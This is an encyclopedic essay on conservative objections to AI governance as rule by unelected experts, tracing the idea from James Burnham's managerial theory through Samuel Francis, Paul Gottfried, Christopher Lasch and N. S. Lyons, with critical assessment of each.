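# Anti-technocratic conservative thought and opposition to AI governance

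## What AI governance is, and the objection that it is rule by experts

Anti-technocratic conservatism is a strand of right-wing thought, most developed in the United States, that opposes government by unelected experts. AI governance means the laws, public bodies and international agreements through which states try to steer how companies build and release artificial intelligence. The two came into contact in the 2020s, when governments began to consider rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and sought advice from specialists in AI risk. Some conservatives saw this as another case of the expert rule they already opposed. They object that a small group of credentialed people would decide for everyone else which AI systems are too dangerous to have, and that nobody gave that group the right. Other conservatives, who share this suspicion of unaccountable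 elites, want the government to regulate AI companies more strictly.

### Licences, institutes and treaties

Most of the dispute concerns three policy tools. The strongest is licensing, which requires a company to get official approval before it trains or releases an advanced AI model. A licensing authority can forbid a release and punish a company that goes ahead anyway, but it has no power over a developer who works entirely abroad and cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

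Congress has passed no such requirement, though drafts exist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block models and a duty of care for AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. The effect of such a bill depends mostly on what counts as "unsafe". Legislators write the word, but someone with a laboratory has to apply it to actual models, and the dispute is over who that should be.

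An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it usually has no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop the company from releasing one.

International agreements range from nonbinding joint declarations to treaties, and some proposals add a standing body to monitor compliance. A treaty can require the states that ratify it to pass and enforce laws on their own companies, but it cannot bind states that stay out.

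The charge of rule by experts fits a licensing board most easily, because a board gives orders. A critic who makes the charge against an institute that only publishes reports must also argue, for example, that officials will come to treat those reports as binding or that a later statute will make them so.

### Technocracy and the administrative state

Technocracy is government in which claimed expertise, rather than election or consent, determines what the state does. Hardly any country is fully technocratic, but a milder form is common and most people accept it. In this form, a legislature delegates decisions such as setting interest rates to a central bank or approving drugs to a medicines agency. Defenders usually describe this as a division of labour in which elected politicians choose the ends and specialists choose the most efficient means.

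Critics doubt that ends and means can be kept separate. A virologist can estimate the chance that an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, but deciding whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is worth accepting for better medicine is outside virology. A scientist who approves or blocks the model makes both judgments.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev write that those who warn of human extinction from AI, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, favour "expert-led AI governance, sidelining broader democratic deliberation". That is a one-line summary of a large literature. In the text from this camp that they examined closely, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international controls and an "off switch", which an elected legislature could build as well as a committee could. The evidence therefore supports a tendency to favour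 expert rule, and critics who treat this as a settled programme go further than the evidence does. Suspicion of expert rule is also not confined to the right. The same two researchers found a rejection of technocratic hierarchies in the manifesto of DAIR, a research institute on the left that works on present harms of AI.

The administrative state is the body of agencies that make and enforce rules under powers delegated by a legislature. Congress passes a statute in general terms, an agency writes the detailed rules, and the agency's staff apply them to particular firms. Conservative critics tend to include their objection in the definition. The political scientist Joseph Postell, in a 2012 passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Quotes about the administrative state*, described policymaking authority as "unlimited, centralized, and delegated to unelected bureaucrats". The Heritage Foundation's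 *From Administrative State to Constitutional Government* describes the agencies as a "fourth branch" that combines the powers of the other three.

Defenders reply that this misdescribes how agencies work. According to an abstract from the Hoover Institution, agencies may sometimes overstep, but anyone who sees them from the inside will find it very hard to object to an unelected fourth branch. Trust in agencies also has a conservative precedent. Thomas (2026), in *Legitimacy and the Problem of the Administrative State*, recalls that Antonin Scalia, later the leading conservative on the Supreme Court, argued in the 1980s that judges should defer to agencies' readings of the law. Scalia considered this democratic because voters elect a new president, whose appointees then reinterpret the rules to match. The Supreme Court has since overturned the doctrine he was defending.

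Thomas also notes that popular writers on the right now use "administrative state" and "deep state" as synonyms, although "deep state" originally meant subversive activity by intelligence and national security agencies. An office that licensed AI models would belong to the administrative state even if it did nothing subversive.

### Legitimacy, and a panel that gets it right

Legitimacy is the right to rule. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, ask why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) draws two distinctions. The first is between de facto authority, which people obey, and legitimate authority, which has the right it claims. The second is between two uses of the word. Some writers, following the sociologist Max Weber, use it descriptively, for people's *belief* that their rulers have a right to rule, while most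 philosophers use it for a standard that rulers can fail to meet. A conservative who calls an AI agency illegitimate normally means that it fails this standard, so a poll showing that the public trusts the agency would not refute the charge.

Someone can accept the experts' findings and still object to their power to decide. Suppose Congress creates a panel of scientists and lets it block any AI model it finds unacceptably dangerous. The panel tests a company's model, finds that it gives an amateur real help in making a nerve agent, and forbids its release. A lawyer checks the panel's methods, finds them correct, and does not want the model released either. She still holds that the panel had no business forbidding anything, because she cannot vote the scientists out, even if they are wrong.

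The lawyer's position is consistent, because being right about a question doesn't give someone the authority to decide it. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop drinking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to take away the patient's alcohol. Similarly, someone who loses a lawsuit can think the judge was wrong and still accept that the decision was the judge's to make. More evidence about nerve agents therefore won't change the lawyer's mind, since she already accepts the evidence.

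The best reply to her is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", which holds that one party has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first party's directives than by judging for themselves. The company already has strong reasons not to help poisoners. If it would act on them more reliably by obeying the panel than by trusting its own judgment as a launch date approaches, then for Raz the panel has authority over it, largely because of the panel's expertise.

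The lawyer can answer that the panel's advantage is only in chemistry, and that seven chemists may be no better than seven of her neighbours at judging how much danger the country should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits. Or she can reject Raz's starting point and side with John Locke, who held that no one can be put under another's political power without consent. The panel's defenders will reply that she did consent indirectly, because she helped elect the Congress that wrote the statute.

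That is a good reply, and it narrows the disagreement to how much power a legislature may delegate and how easily it can take that power back. If the president can dismiss the panel's members, and its orders lapse after ninety days unless Congress confirms them, that answers much of the lawyer's complaint without changing the science. She could still object that Congress would confirm every order unread. But she also has to say who would decide instead of the panel, and usually that is the company's own staff, who are also unelected.

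### Three objections that are not about legitimacy

In political speech, the legitimacy objection usually comes with claims that regulation costs too much, that the danger is unreal and that a rival country will win the race. The panel case helps to separate the objection from these claims, because each claim would still stand even if the panel had a perfect right to rule.

The cost objection is that the panel's testing delays the product by three months, and that small firms are less able than large ones to bear the legal fees and the delay. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) lists the claim that regulation "entrenches incumbents" among the beliefs of the pro-technology right. A cheap and quick test would answer this objection, but not the lawyer's, which does not depend on how long the test takes.

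Someone who thinks the danger isn't real believes that the scientists are wrong in their finding, or that the whole field rests on science fiction. Oldenburg and Papyshev find this tone in the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, which portrays people who urge precaution as Luddites influenced by *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. A clear demonstration of harm ought to change such a person's mind. The lawyer holds the opposite view, since she accepts that the harm is real.

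The race objection is that even if the danger is real and the panel's authority is legitimate, a Chinese laboratory will release an equally capable model anyway. *City Journal*, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, puts it as "If conservatives try to crush AI, the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wins." A verified agreement with Beijing would answer this objection, but for many conservatives it would make the legitimacy problem worse by adding foreign officials to the unelected ones. Some on the right also doubt the objection's premise. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a *New Atlantis* essay on the end of the pact between technologists and social conservatives, describes the "AI race" as a call for endless investment "with no clear condition for what counts as a win".

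The City Journal essay also shows how easily the arguments get mixed. It bases its case for supporting AI on growth and China, then warns that if conservatives tune out, AI ethicists, "progressives with fancy degrees", will rig the models. That warning is about who decides, and it doesn't depend on the points about growth or China.

### Conservative groups and the state

Four groups on the right matter most for the history of the objection, and they want quite different things from government.

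Paleoconservatives came to prominence in the 1980s as opponents of the managerial state, mass immigration and foreign intervention. They drew much of their view of the state from James Burnham's theory of the managerial class, and they tend to prefer shrinking the federal bureaucracy to staffing it with allies. They also dislike the technology industry. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, published in the leading paleoconservative magazine, Chronicles, criticizes Andreessen, who had responded to the pope's appeal to take the moral weight of AI seriously with a mocking meme.

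National conservatism, a movement organised around conferences since 2019, treats the independent nation as the basis of political order. Its supporters are more willing than paleoconservatives to use a strong state at home, and more wary of any authority above the nation. According to *Excerpts on AI*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller used one of these conferences to tell the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company with large defence contracts, that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

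Post-liberals, many of them Catholic, reject the liberal idea that government should stay neutral between views of the good life, and want it to pursue a substantive common good. Patrick Deneen and the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule are the best known. Vermeule is an awkward ally for anyone who wants to abolish agencies, since Thomas counts him among the scholars who have tried to give administrative government firmer moral foundations. On a view like his, an AI agency is wrong if it serves bad ends, not simply because it exists.

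The tech right consists of founders and investors, allied with the American right, who want AI built fast and with few rules. They disagree about the state. The New Atlantis contrasts Katherine Boyle of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who sees families and technologists as natural partners against uncontrolled state power, with Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, who call for "close collaboration" between the industry and the government. In one speech, Vice President J. D. Vance repeatedly denied any tension between the technologists and the common-good conservatives. Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, took these denials as excellent evidence that the tension was urgent.

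Free-market conservatives often reach the same verdict on AI regulation without sharing any of this reasoning. Thomas describes libertarian legal scholars who start from property and limited government. Richard Epstein laments the loss of the right to enter and leave markets freely, and Randy Barnett wants courts to presume in favour of liberty until the government proves that a restriction is necessary. If Congress abolished the panel and voted on every model itself, the lawyer's objection would largely vanish, but Epstein's and Barnett's would remain. Philip Hamburger belongs partly to both camps. Thomas places him with the libertarians, but his argument is about the right to rule, since he compares administrative power to the old prerogative that English kings exercised outside the regular courts.

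None of these groups speaks for the whole right on AI. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, later cut to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, reportedly with help from the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. *The Right Needs AI Realism*, an essay in The American Conservative, reports that in 2026 more than 60 allies of Donald Trump urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models before release, which is a form of licensing. The essay rejects any "safety bureaucracy" and, just as firmly, the technology industry as a governing class.

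Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, calls the wary camp the Skeptics and finds them mostly among religious and populist conservatives, with Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as a leading voice. They propose limits on minors' use of chatbots and on building data centres. According to Nicastro, one of their chief fears is the concentration of vast power in a tiny, unaccountable elite, by which they mean the people who run technology companies.

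## Burnham's theory of the managerial class

The American philosopher James Burnham (1905–1987) gave the right its best-known account of who rules a modern society, but he developed it before he became a conservative. In the 1930s he belonged to the exiled Bolshevik Leon Trotsky's movement. He came to the question of who rules through a dispute among socialists over what to call Stalin's Russia, which had got rid of its capitalists without becoming classless. According to an essay in Tablet, the Italian writer Bruno Rizzi argued in 1939 that a kind of bureaucratic collectivism would follow capitalism. Burnham had no access to Rizzi's work and knew the idea from Trotsky's attack on it.

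In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) extended the idea from Russia to the whole industrial world. He argued that capitalism was ending, that socialism would not replace it, and that power was passing to the people who run large organisations. He presented this as a morally neutral description and said the outcome went against his own hopes.

### Ownership means control

Burnham's theory starts by defining a ruling class as a group that has special control over access to the instruments of production (land, factories, mines, railways) and takes a favoured share of what they produce. Medieval lords held this position over land, and capitalists later held it over industry, with courts and police enforcing their property rights. The definition omits legal title because Burnham considered title without control worthless. In his view, a man who cannot keep other people out of a house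 does not own it, whatever the deeds say.

Burnham applied this definition to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. They found that in 65 per cent of these companies, which held 80 per cent of the group's assets, the top officials owned little stock but gathered enough shareholders' votes by proxy to control the board and stay in office. This became known as the separation of ownership and control. Burnham thought the phrase made no sense, since whoever controls a company owns it in the only way that counts. In his view, the two powers in his definition of ownership had separated. Rich families still drew the largest incomes, while hired officials decided whom to employ and how to run the plant.

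Burnham expected such a split to close in favour of whoever controlled access. His precedent was Merovingian France, where the Mayor of the Palace began as head of the king's servants. The Mayors gradually took over the government, kept the kings on for generations as puppets, and finally took the crown.

To show who the managers are, Burnham imagines a car company. Only the people who organise the materials, machines and workers to build the cars are managers in his sense. Others set prices and arrange loans so that the company makes a profit. Bankers and big financiers appoint directors and merge the company with others, while many stockholders only collect dividends. Henry Ford once did all of this himself, but by 1941 different people usually did each job. Burnham argues that the cars would still get built if the bankers and stockholders vanished, but not if the managers did.

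Burnham's definition of a manager leaves out some people his admirers would include. The president of a large corporation often does not qualify, because he looks after profits. Neither do scientists and engineers, whom Burnham calls "merely highly skilled workers" unless they also direct others. A toxicologist who advises an agency is therefore not a manager, but the bureau head who acts on the advice is.

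Burnham's inference that those who run production will rule society is weaker than he makes it sound. Being indispensable is not enough to make managers rulers, since a railway also stops without its signalmen. Managers must have some power that signalmen lack, and the best candidate in Burnham is the power to hire and fire, which he calls "the very heart" of control over access. But owners who can dismiss the managers still hold that power in reserve. Burnham admitted that this was true of the United States in 1941, and based his argument on the direction of change.

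### From Congress to the bureaus

Burnham thought managers could no longer use their position to become great capitalists, because only one new family had joined America's sixty richest since the First World War. He expected the state to take over the major industries and the managers to run the state, which would then be their collective "property". He could cite a federal workforce that had doubled in ten years to more than a million, and federal investment that had totaled more than five times private investment over the previous seven or eight years.

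Burnham argues that such a process would not stop at a mixture of public and private enterprise. Each time the government takes over part of the economy, capitalists can turn the change to their advantage, for example by selling materials for public works, but the private sector that gives them their bargaining power keeps shrinking. He compares them to a poker player who covers every bet while his opponent steals chips from the bottom of his pile. Once most production comes under government ownership or control, the capitalists have lost. Because Burnham counts regulation as a partial transfer of ownership, a defender of the theory can always claim that the tipping point has already passed.

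Burnham argued that as the state takes over more of the economy, sovereignty moves from parliament to administrative agencies. By "sovereignty" he meant the body people recognise as the lawmaker, regardless of who has influence behind it. Under capitalism that body was a parliament. It was slow and full of lawyers, but the delay mattered little when the state only collected a few taxes and punished crimes. A state that runs shipyards and power stations needs faster decisions, so Congress had given its powers away in one law after another. A lawyer who wanted to know the law in 1941 had to read the rulings of bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. Conservatives now describe the administrative state in much the same way, including the complaint that the executive branch has become legislative and judicial as well.

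Congress could in theory have kept control of general policy and supervised the bureaus. Burnham dismisses this in a few lines, arguing that parliaments belong to the old order and that the public comes to despise them. The possibility deserved a fuller discussion, because the modern defence of delegation relies on this arrangement.

A ruling class also needs an ideology, which for Burnham is a set of ideas that serves the rulers' interests and also appeals to the ruled. Managerial ideologies replace private enterprise with planning and opportunity with jobs, and they put less emphasis on rights and more on duties. The intellectuals who write them mostly believe they speak for humanity. Burnham counted Leninism and fascism as managerial ideologies, and Roosevelt's New Deal as a more primitive one. He also included Technocracy, an American movement that wanted engineers to run the economy,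 and thought it failed partly because it was too frank about who would rule.

Burnham denied that the New Deal was the same thing as Nazism and claimed only that both moved in the same direction. This is a loose test, though, because it puts unemployment relief and a one-party dictatorship on a single line without showing how far along it a country can go before anyone loses their freedom.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a test case

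Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell electricity in a poor part of the South. Burnham cites it as both an employer of managers and one of the new lawmaking agencies.

The public owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), so its ownership is very widely dispersed, and the owners have no shares to sell. No stockholders collect dividends and no bankers choose the directors. Administrators run the dams under a small board that the president appoints. They decide whom to hire, which lines to build and what to charge, so they control access to the TVA, which by Burnham's main criterion makes them its owners.

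A favoured share for the TVA's managers is harder to find. In the early decades the gains went mainly to households and factories that bought cheap power, and Burnham notes that private companies could distribute the current or build plants nearby to use it. He would reply that a favoured share follows control within a fairly short time. At the TVA it took much longer, but by 2019 the chief executive was making about $8 million a year, more than anyone else on the federal payroll.

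In 2020 the management of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began to replace some of its technology staff with contractors who used foreign workers. President Trump dismissed the chairman and another director, and within days the management abandoned the plan. An elected politician had the final say over hiring, the power Burnham considers central to control.

Burnham would probably have seen a president's occasional interventions as a sign of fading power. He wrote that American capitalists still had a veto in 1941, and he thought they were losing control because they seldom used it. But a rare veto is equally consistent with firm control, because managers who know the boss can fire them will try not to give cause. Counting interventions can't show which explanation is right. That takes a real conflict, and in this one the managers backed down.

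### Why somebody always rules

In *The Machiavellians* (1943), Burnham turned from who was taking power to why a minority always has it. The book explains the ideas of Machiavelli and four later writers, Gaetano Mosca, Robert Michels, Vilfredo Pareto and Georges Sorel. According to the Kirk Center's *Only Power Restrains Power*, Burnham valued them for trying to study political power by the scientific method.

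The main claim comes from Mosca, who held, according to Mattick's (1943) review of the book, that every society divides into a ruling minority and a ruled majority, and always will. Michels supplied the best reason for it, which the critic Irving Howe (1944) calls the argument from organisation. A large body of people can't decide everything together, so it appoints officials. The officials gain experience, control the information and run the meetings at which members might replace them. Nobody has to be greedy for this to happen, and Michels found it in socialist parties that believed in equality.

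Burnham also appealed to human nature, but this argument was weak. Howe (1943) quotes him as arguing that despotism seems closer to human nature than freedom because despotic regimes have been far more common than free ones. The same reasoning would make illiteracy closer to human nature than literacy, since most people in history could not read.

A minority cannot rule by force alone. It needs what Mosca called a political formula, a principle that makes its rule seem rightful to the people under it. The divine right of kings was one. RealClearHistory's *Even Democracy Breeds Power-Hungry Rulers* (2021) gives "the people rule" as the American one, though a small number of people make, interpret and carry out the laws. The rulers may well believe their own formula. Burnham wrote in 1941 that whether an ideology is true or false is irrelevant, and that the useful question is whose interests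 it expresses.

Burnham's theory is awkward for conservatives who want to use it against unelected experts. The complaint that nobody elected the members of an agency depends on the idea that power should come from the people, which Burnham also treats as a formula for justifying rule. His theory can help a critic show that officials serve themselves, but not that they have no right to rule, because he sets aside the question of right. For that, the critic needs a premise from somewhere else, such as Locke on consent.

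Burnham looks to opposition, rather than legitimacy, to restrain rulers. In a passage quoted in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, he writes that no theory, promise or religion will restrain them and that "Only power restrains power." He argues that liberty survives when opponents of the chief power have real social strength behind them. Without it, he writes in a passage from Goodreads' *The Machiavellians Quotes*, they matter as little as court jesters.

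In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham assumed that Nazi Germany was more efficient than the democracies. In *The Machiavellians*, he granted that free speech might have saved the Germans from some of their strategic mistakes. George Orwell's *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) noted this reversal. Burnham also took up Pareto's idea of the circulation of elites, that a ruling class lasts longer if it keeps admitting able people from below. An essay in The American Conservative treats *The Machiavellians* as Burnham's answer to Orwell on how liberty can survive. Orwell had read the book and was not reassured, since Burnham still held that capitalism was finished and that people could at most guide what came next.

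In the longer extract in Powerbase's *James Burnham*, Burnham holds that priests, soldiers, labour leaders, businessmen and bureaucrats will all make the same basic use of power. So a movement that replaces one set of officials installs another with the same interest in keeping power. If an agency closes, its power goes to some other minority, perhaps the heads of the firms it supervised. Burnham advises keeping several elites strong and opposed to one another, and this applies to conservative elites as much as to liberal ones.

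The two books also conflict. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham expected the managerial state to absorb private business and to tie the unions and farm organisations to itself. The remedy he proposed in *The Machiavellians* (1943) depends on opposition from those same bodies, so it can work only where his forecast was wrong.

### What became of the forecasts

Burnham wanted readers to judge him on evidence. He wrote that a theory of history only has to be more probable than its rivals, which in his case were the theories that predicted the survival of capitalism or a workers' revolution.

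| Forecast in 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The managers complete their rise about fifty years after the First World War, perhaps sooner, and the state owns the major industries. | Private firms still own most industry in the United States, western Europe and Japan. |
| Capitalism cannot end mass unemployment. | American unemployment fell below 2 per cent during the war, and its yearly average stayed under 7 per cent until the mid-1970s. |
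| Germany will probably win, and its unification of Europe is irreversible in any case. | Germany lost in 1945, and separate European states returned. |
| Three super-states form around the United States, Germany and Japan. | Two superpowers emerged, the United States and the Soviet Union. |
| Russia splits, its west drawn to Europe and its east to Asia. | The Soviet Union won the war and gained territory. It broke up in 1991 into its constituent republics. |
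| Capitalism will not return to Russia. | Russia privatised most of its industry in the 1990s. |
| The British Empire breaks up. | It did, mostly within twenty-five years. |
| Colonised peoples cannot win more than nominal independence. | Dozens of new states appeared after 1945, though many stayed dependent on richer ones. |
| The 1940 presidential election may be the last regular one in America, or the next to last. | Americans have held one every four years since. |
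| The United States fully enters the war during 1941, unless Britain and Germany make peace. | It did, in December. |
| Lawmaking passes from Congress to the agencies. | Agencies write most detailed federal rules. Congress still creates them, funds them and can abolish them. |

Burnham's correct forecasts about the war and the British Empire owe little to his theory. By early 1941, someone who had never thought about managers could see that Britain was overstretched and that America was sliding towards war. The growth of government agencies supports his theory better, because his account of the managerial state gives a reason for it. His prediction that the state would own industry most set him apart from people who expected capitalism to survive, and it failed in the West.

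Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* explains how well Burnham's definition of a ruling class fitted the Soviet Union, where managers and party functionaries controlled production and took a preferential share of what was produced. In the 1990s, many Russian factory directors used that control to acquire shares in their plants. Control turned into ownership, as Burnham had predicted, but it was private ownership, which he had thought was gone for good.

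### Orwell, Hanania and Krein

Orwell reduced Burnham's wartime forecasts to four failed prophecies: that Germany was bound to win, that Germany and Japan would survive as great powers, that Germany would not attack Russia before it had beaten Britain, and that Russia would lose. Two of these slightly overstate what Burnham wrote. He called a German victory "likely" and allowed that the contest with Russia might begin before the war ended. In a later note he admitted that he had expected it to begin later than it did. He blamed this on applying his theory too schematically, and left the chapter unchanged.

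Orwell's larger point was that Burnham kept backing whoever was ahead. While Germany was winning, Burnham expected Russia to break apart. By the winter of 1944–45, with the Red Army advancing, he thought Russia was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell attributed this to a worship of power. "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible," he wrote in a passage that Longform's *James Burnham and the Managerial Revolution* reprints. Orwell also found a fascinated admiration in Burnham's portrait of Stalin holding banquets while his people starved.

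Burnham's forecasts show the pattern, but the motive is a guess. The criticism doesn't need it, since anyone who simply extends current trends will make the same mistakes. Orwell made one himself in the same essay when he called capitalism "now obviously doomed", shortly before it began a quarter-century of exceptionally fast growth in the West. He was also more generous to Burnham than people who cite him against Burnham tend to suggest. He found the theory extremely plausible as an account of what was already happening, above all in Russia, and the Washington Examiner's *The Managers vs. the Managed* quotes his verdict that Burnham was probably "more right than wrong about the present and the immediate past". Orwell thought Burnham was most wrong about the United States, the country that matters most for an argument about American agencies.

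In *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, the political writer Richard Hanania (2024) calls the book a terrible job of forecasting. He says its present-day admirers reason that because Burnham wrote about managerial elites, and there seem to be a lot of managers and bureaucrats around, he must have understood modern society. This doesn't follow, because Max Weber had described the spread of bureaucracy a generation earlier without predicting the end of private property. The number of managers therefore can't be evidence for the parts of the theory that are Burnham's own. A reader can still apply the control test to a company or an agency without believing any of the forecasts.

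In his 2017 *American Affairs* essay "James Burnham's Managerial Elite", Julius Krein argues for reading Burnham as a guide to the present. He writes that conservatives have long caricatured a decadent liberal elite, and liberals a conservative plutocracy, but few people have tried to understand how the two work as parts of the same elite and maintain the same order. If he is right, an election that replaces one party with the other changes much less than either party claims. This is a serious use of Burnham, and it doesn't depend on his failed prediction that the state would take over industries such as steel.

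Burnham's theory requires managers to form one class with common interests, which a critic in Partisan Review (1942) questioned within a year of the book's publication. Burnham had contrasted two men who organised American war production, the financier Bernard Baruch in the First World War and William Knudsen, a production man by training, in the Second. He took the change as a sign that managers were replacing capitalists. The critic pointed out that Knudsen had stuck to business as usual while Baruch was working closely with the government's price controllers, so a man's place in Burnham's scheme did not predict which side he took.

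The scheme has become harder to apply since then. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds special shares that give him most of the votes, much as Ford once combined ownership and management, and many hired executives now take most of their pay in stock. A Meta founder, a hired executive and a bureau head have different relations to property and often want different things from the government. If they belong to one ruling class, something other than their jobs must unite them, and later conservatives argued that it was a shared ideology.

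## From Burnham's managers to a ruling class with its own ideology

Burnham himself began to describe officials by their politics as well as their jobs. In 1959, as a senior editor of the conservative magazine National Review, he published an article calling the bureaucracy the fourth branch of government. Byrne (2025), in *James Burnham: An Intellectual Biography*, quotes his claim that a cabinet secretary often becomes the "dupe or tool or front" of the permanent staff he is supposed to direct. Burnham's example was the Public Health Service, whose career officers pressed for bigger government health programmes because these would increase their own power. He thought they need not be socialists, though they usually voted liberal.

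This claim is smaller and more plausible than the one Burnham made in 1941, and it doesn't require the state to own industry. But it makes political opinion one of the marks of the group, and the writers who followed him relied on that mark more and more.

### Samuel Francis and the Middle American Radicals

Samuel Francis (1947–2005) was a newspaper columnist with a doctorate in history. He advised Pat Buchanan, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in the 1990s as an opponent of immigration and free trade. Chronicles' *The Man Who Identified the Deep State* opens with Francis's 1987 complaint that the American right had "yet to come to terms with" Burnham's thought. His own longest attempt to do so, *Leviathan and Its Enemies*, was published in 2016, after his death.

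Francis starts with the twentieth century, when companies, governments, unions, universities and broadcasters grew too large for an owner or a town meeting to run. Power passed to the administrators, lawyers, engineers, personnel officers and advertising people who had the skills to run them. Francis treats these people as one class because they all gain when organisations grow, whoever employs them. He then argues that this class has a motive to weaken whatever lets people manage without large organisations, such as the family firm, the church and the small town, and that liberal culture does this on its behalf.

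For this last step, Francis borrowed from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that the bourgeoisie rules partly through "cultural hegemony", its hold over schools, newspapers and churches. Byrne explains that Francis applied this idea to managers, who in his view now use these institutions against the bourgeoisie. Francis saw a dispute over public money for art as a dispute over who "gets to define the norms" of American life.

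Francis also changed the test for membership in the class from control over access to the factory, which Burnham had used, to having the skills that mass organisations need. His test admits the toxicologist, whom Burnham had left out as a mere skilled worker. The argument is weakest where it infers shared interests from shared skills, since a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency and a lawyer at an oil refinery have the same training but may spend their whole careers fighting each other.

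Francis set the "Middle American Radicals" against the managers, taking the term from the sociologist Donald Warren. In surveys in the 1970s, Warren had found that many people felt squeezed between an elite that despised or ignored them and an underclass that the elite favoured. According to The Bulwark's *He's a Key Thinker of the Radical Right*, Francis saw the radicals as high-school educated, mostly blue-collar, and white ethnic, Baptist or Mormon. He made the attitude Warren described the basis of a class that could take power, with its own values of family, neighbourhood, church and nation. Mises Review quotes his advice to the right to "enhance the polarization of Middle Americans from the incumbent regime" and to stop forming coalitions with the regime's defenders.

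### Francis's racism

Francis was a racist, and his racism was part of his politics. At a 1994 conference of the white nationalist magazine American Renaissance he urged whites to reassert their identity "in explicitly racial terms". The Washington Times dismissed him the next year. He later edited the newsletter of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and wrote a statement of principles for it that opposed "all efforts to mix the races of mankind". He said he believed in natural differences between the races and did not think one better than another, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the statement of principles.

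His account of how organisations grow doesn't depend on race, but his account of who should take power from the managers does. The Middle Americans he wanted to mobilise were white, and he set them against both an underclass and an elite. A writer can borrow the first account without the second, but then needs a new definition of "the people".

Later users of Francis's theory have dealt with its racial part in different ways. A Chronicles review complains that Michael Lind, in *The New Class War* (2020), never names Francis and credits Julius Krein instead, while Krein mentions Francis only to scold him. First Things' *The Outsider* recommends Francis's work as a guide to populism but predicts that his views on race and religion will "ensure lasting condemnation". Two Republican candidates, Blake Masters and Joe Kent, promoted his writings in the 2022 elections. Lind's silence may be prudent,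 but it hides the source of part of the theory, which readers need to know to check whether the racial part came with it.

### Gottfried on therapy, Lasch on place

Paul Gottfried, a historian of ideas and a friend of Francis, argued in *After Liberalism* (1999) that the managers use their power to manage attitudes. He describes a "therapeutic state", a phrase from the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who used it for governments that treat moral and political questions as matters of health. In Gottfried's account, an older liberal state might punish an employer for refusing to hire black workers, while the therapeutic state also tries to cure him of prejudice through workplace training, schools and speech codes. It therefore treats disagreement as a symptom of illness. Gottfried thinks this helps the state to keep its power, since every person it can accuse of bigotry gives it another reason to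 continue the programme.

The officials Gottfried describes claim to know which beliefs are healthy, rather than how to manage something technical like a dam. Voters can judge a dam's manager by whether the valley floods, but no comparable test exists for claims about healthy beliefs. Conservatives who fear that AI ethicists will train chatbots to hold progressive opinions are making the same kind of argument as Gottfried, usually without mentioning him.

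Two facts count against it, though. Congress passed the main civil rights laws by large majorities, and voters have had sixty years to elect people who would repeal them. And governments have always used schools to form attitudes, including the patriotic and religious ones that many conservatives want schools to teach. So the objection must be to which attitudes are formed, or to who chooses them, rather than to forming attitudes as such, and the question of who chooses is again the question of legitimacy.

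Christopher Lasch (1932–1994), a historian who disliked both the free market and the liberal professions, criticized a similar elite from the left. His book *The Revolt of the Elites* appeared the year after his death. He argued that educated elites move wherever their careers lead and have "removed themselves from the common life" (quoted in Voegeli 2026, *The Political Contradictions of Trumpism*). Old landed families inherited a place and some duties to the people who lived there, but the new elite believes it earned its position and so feels it owes nobody anything. Lasch called meritocracy "a parody of democracy", even when it selects fairly. He pointed to the integration of city schools, which suburban liberals designed while people in the inner city made the sacrifices.

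Voegeli accepts much of this diagnosis but sees no remedy in it, because in a complex society "somebody must run things". He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed in 2017 that anyone facing a dangerous operation would rather have the best surgeon in the class than the worst. That is a good defence of competence, but it doesn't settle who should have authority.

### Lyons and MacIntyre bring the theory up to date

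N. S. Lyons, a pseudonymous writer on China, found a wide readership on the right in August 2023 with the long essay "The China Convergence". In a published extract, Lyons (2023) argues that China and the United States are becoming the same kind of society, in which professional managers try to control everything by technique. The Worthy House's *On N. S. Lyons's "The China Convergence"* (2023), a sympathetic but critical review by Charles Haywood, explains how this happens. Managers benefit from there being more managers, and each layer of organisation creates problems that seem to need another. China's version is "hard", with the party openly using force, while America's is "soft" and works largely through bodies that are formally private.

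Lyons's best example is the British bank Coutts, which closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. Its internal documents said that his views were at odds with its position as an "inclusive organisation". No law required the closure. Lyons argues that a bank in such a system isn't really private and has to show that it follows the party line.

Lyons's evidence on China is weaker. He describes a "social credit" system that gives each person a single score, but only some local trials scored individuals. The system consists mostly of blacklists, above all of people who ignore court judgments, and compliance records for companies. He also quotes Orwell as prophesying that "Capitalism is disappearing, but Socialism is not replacing it". Orwell was summarising Burnham in an essay that attacks him, and Haywood objects that Lyons leaves the attack out.

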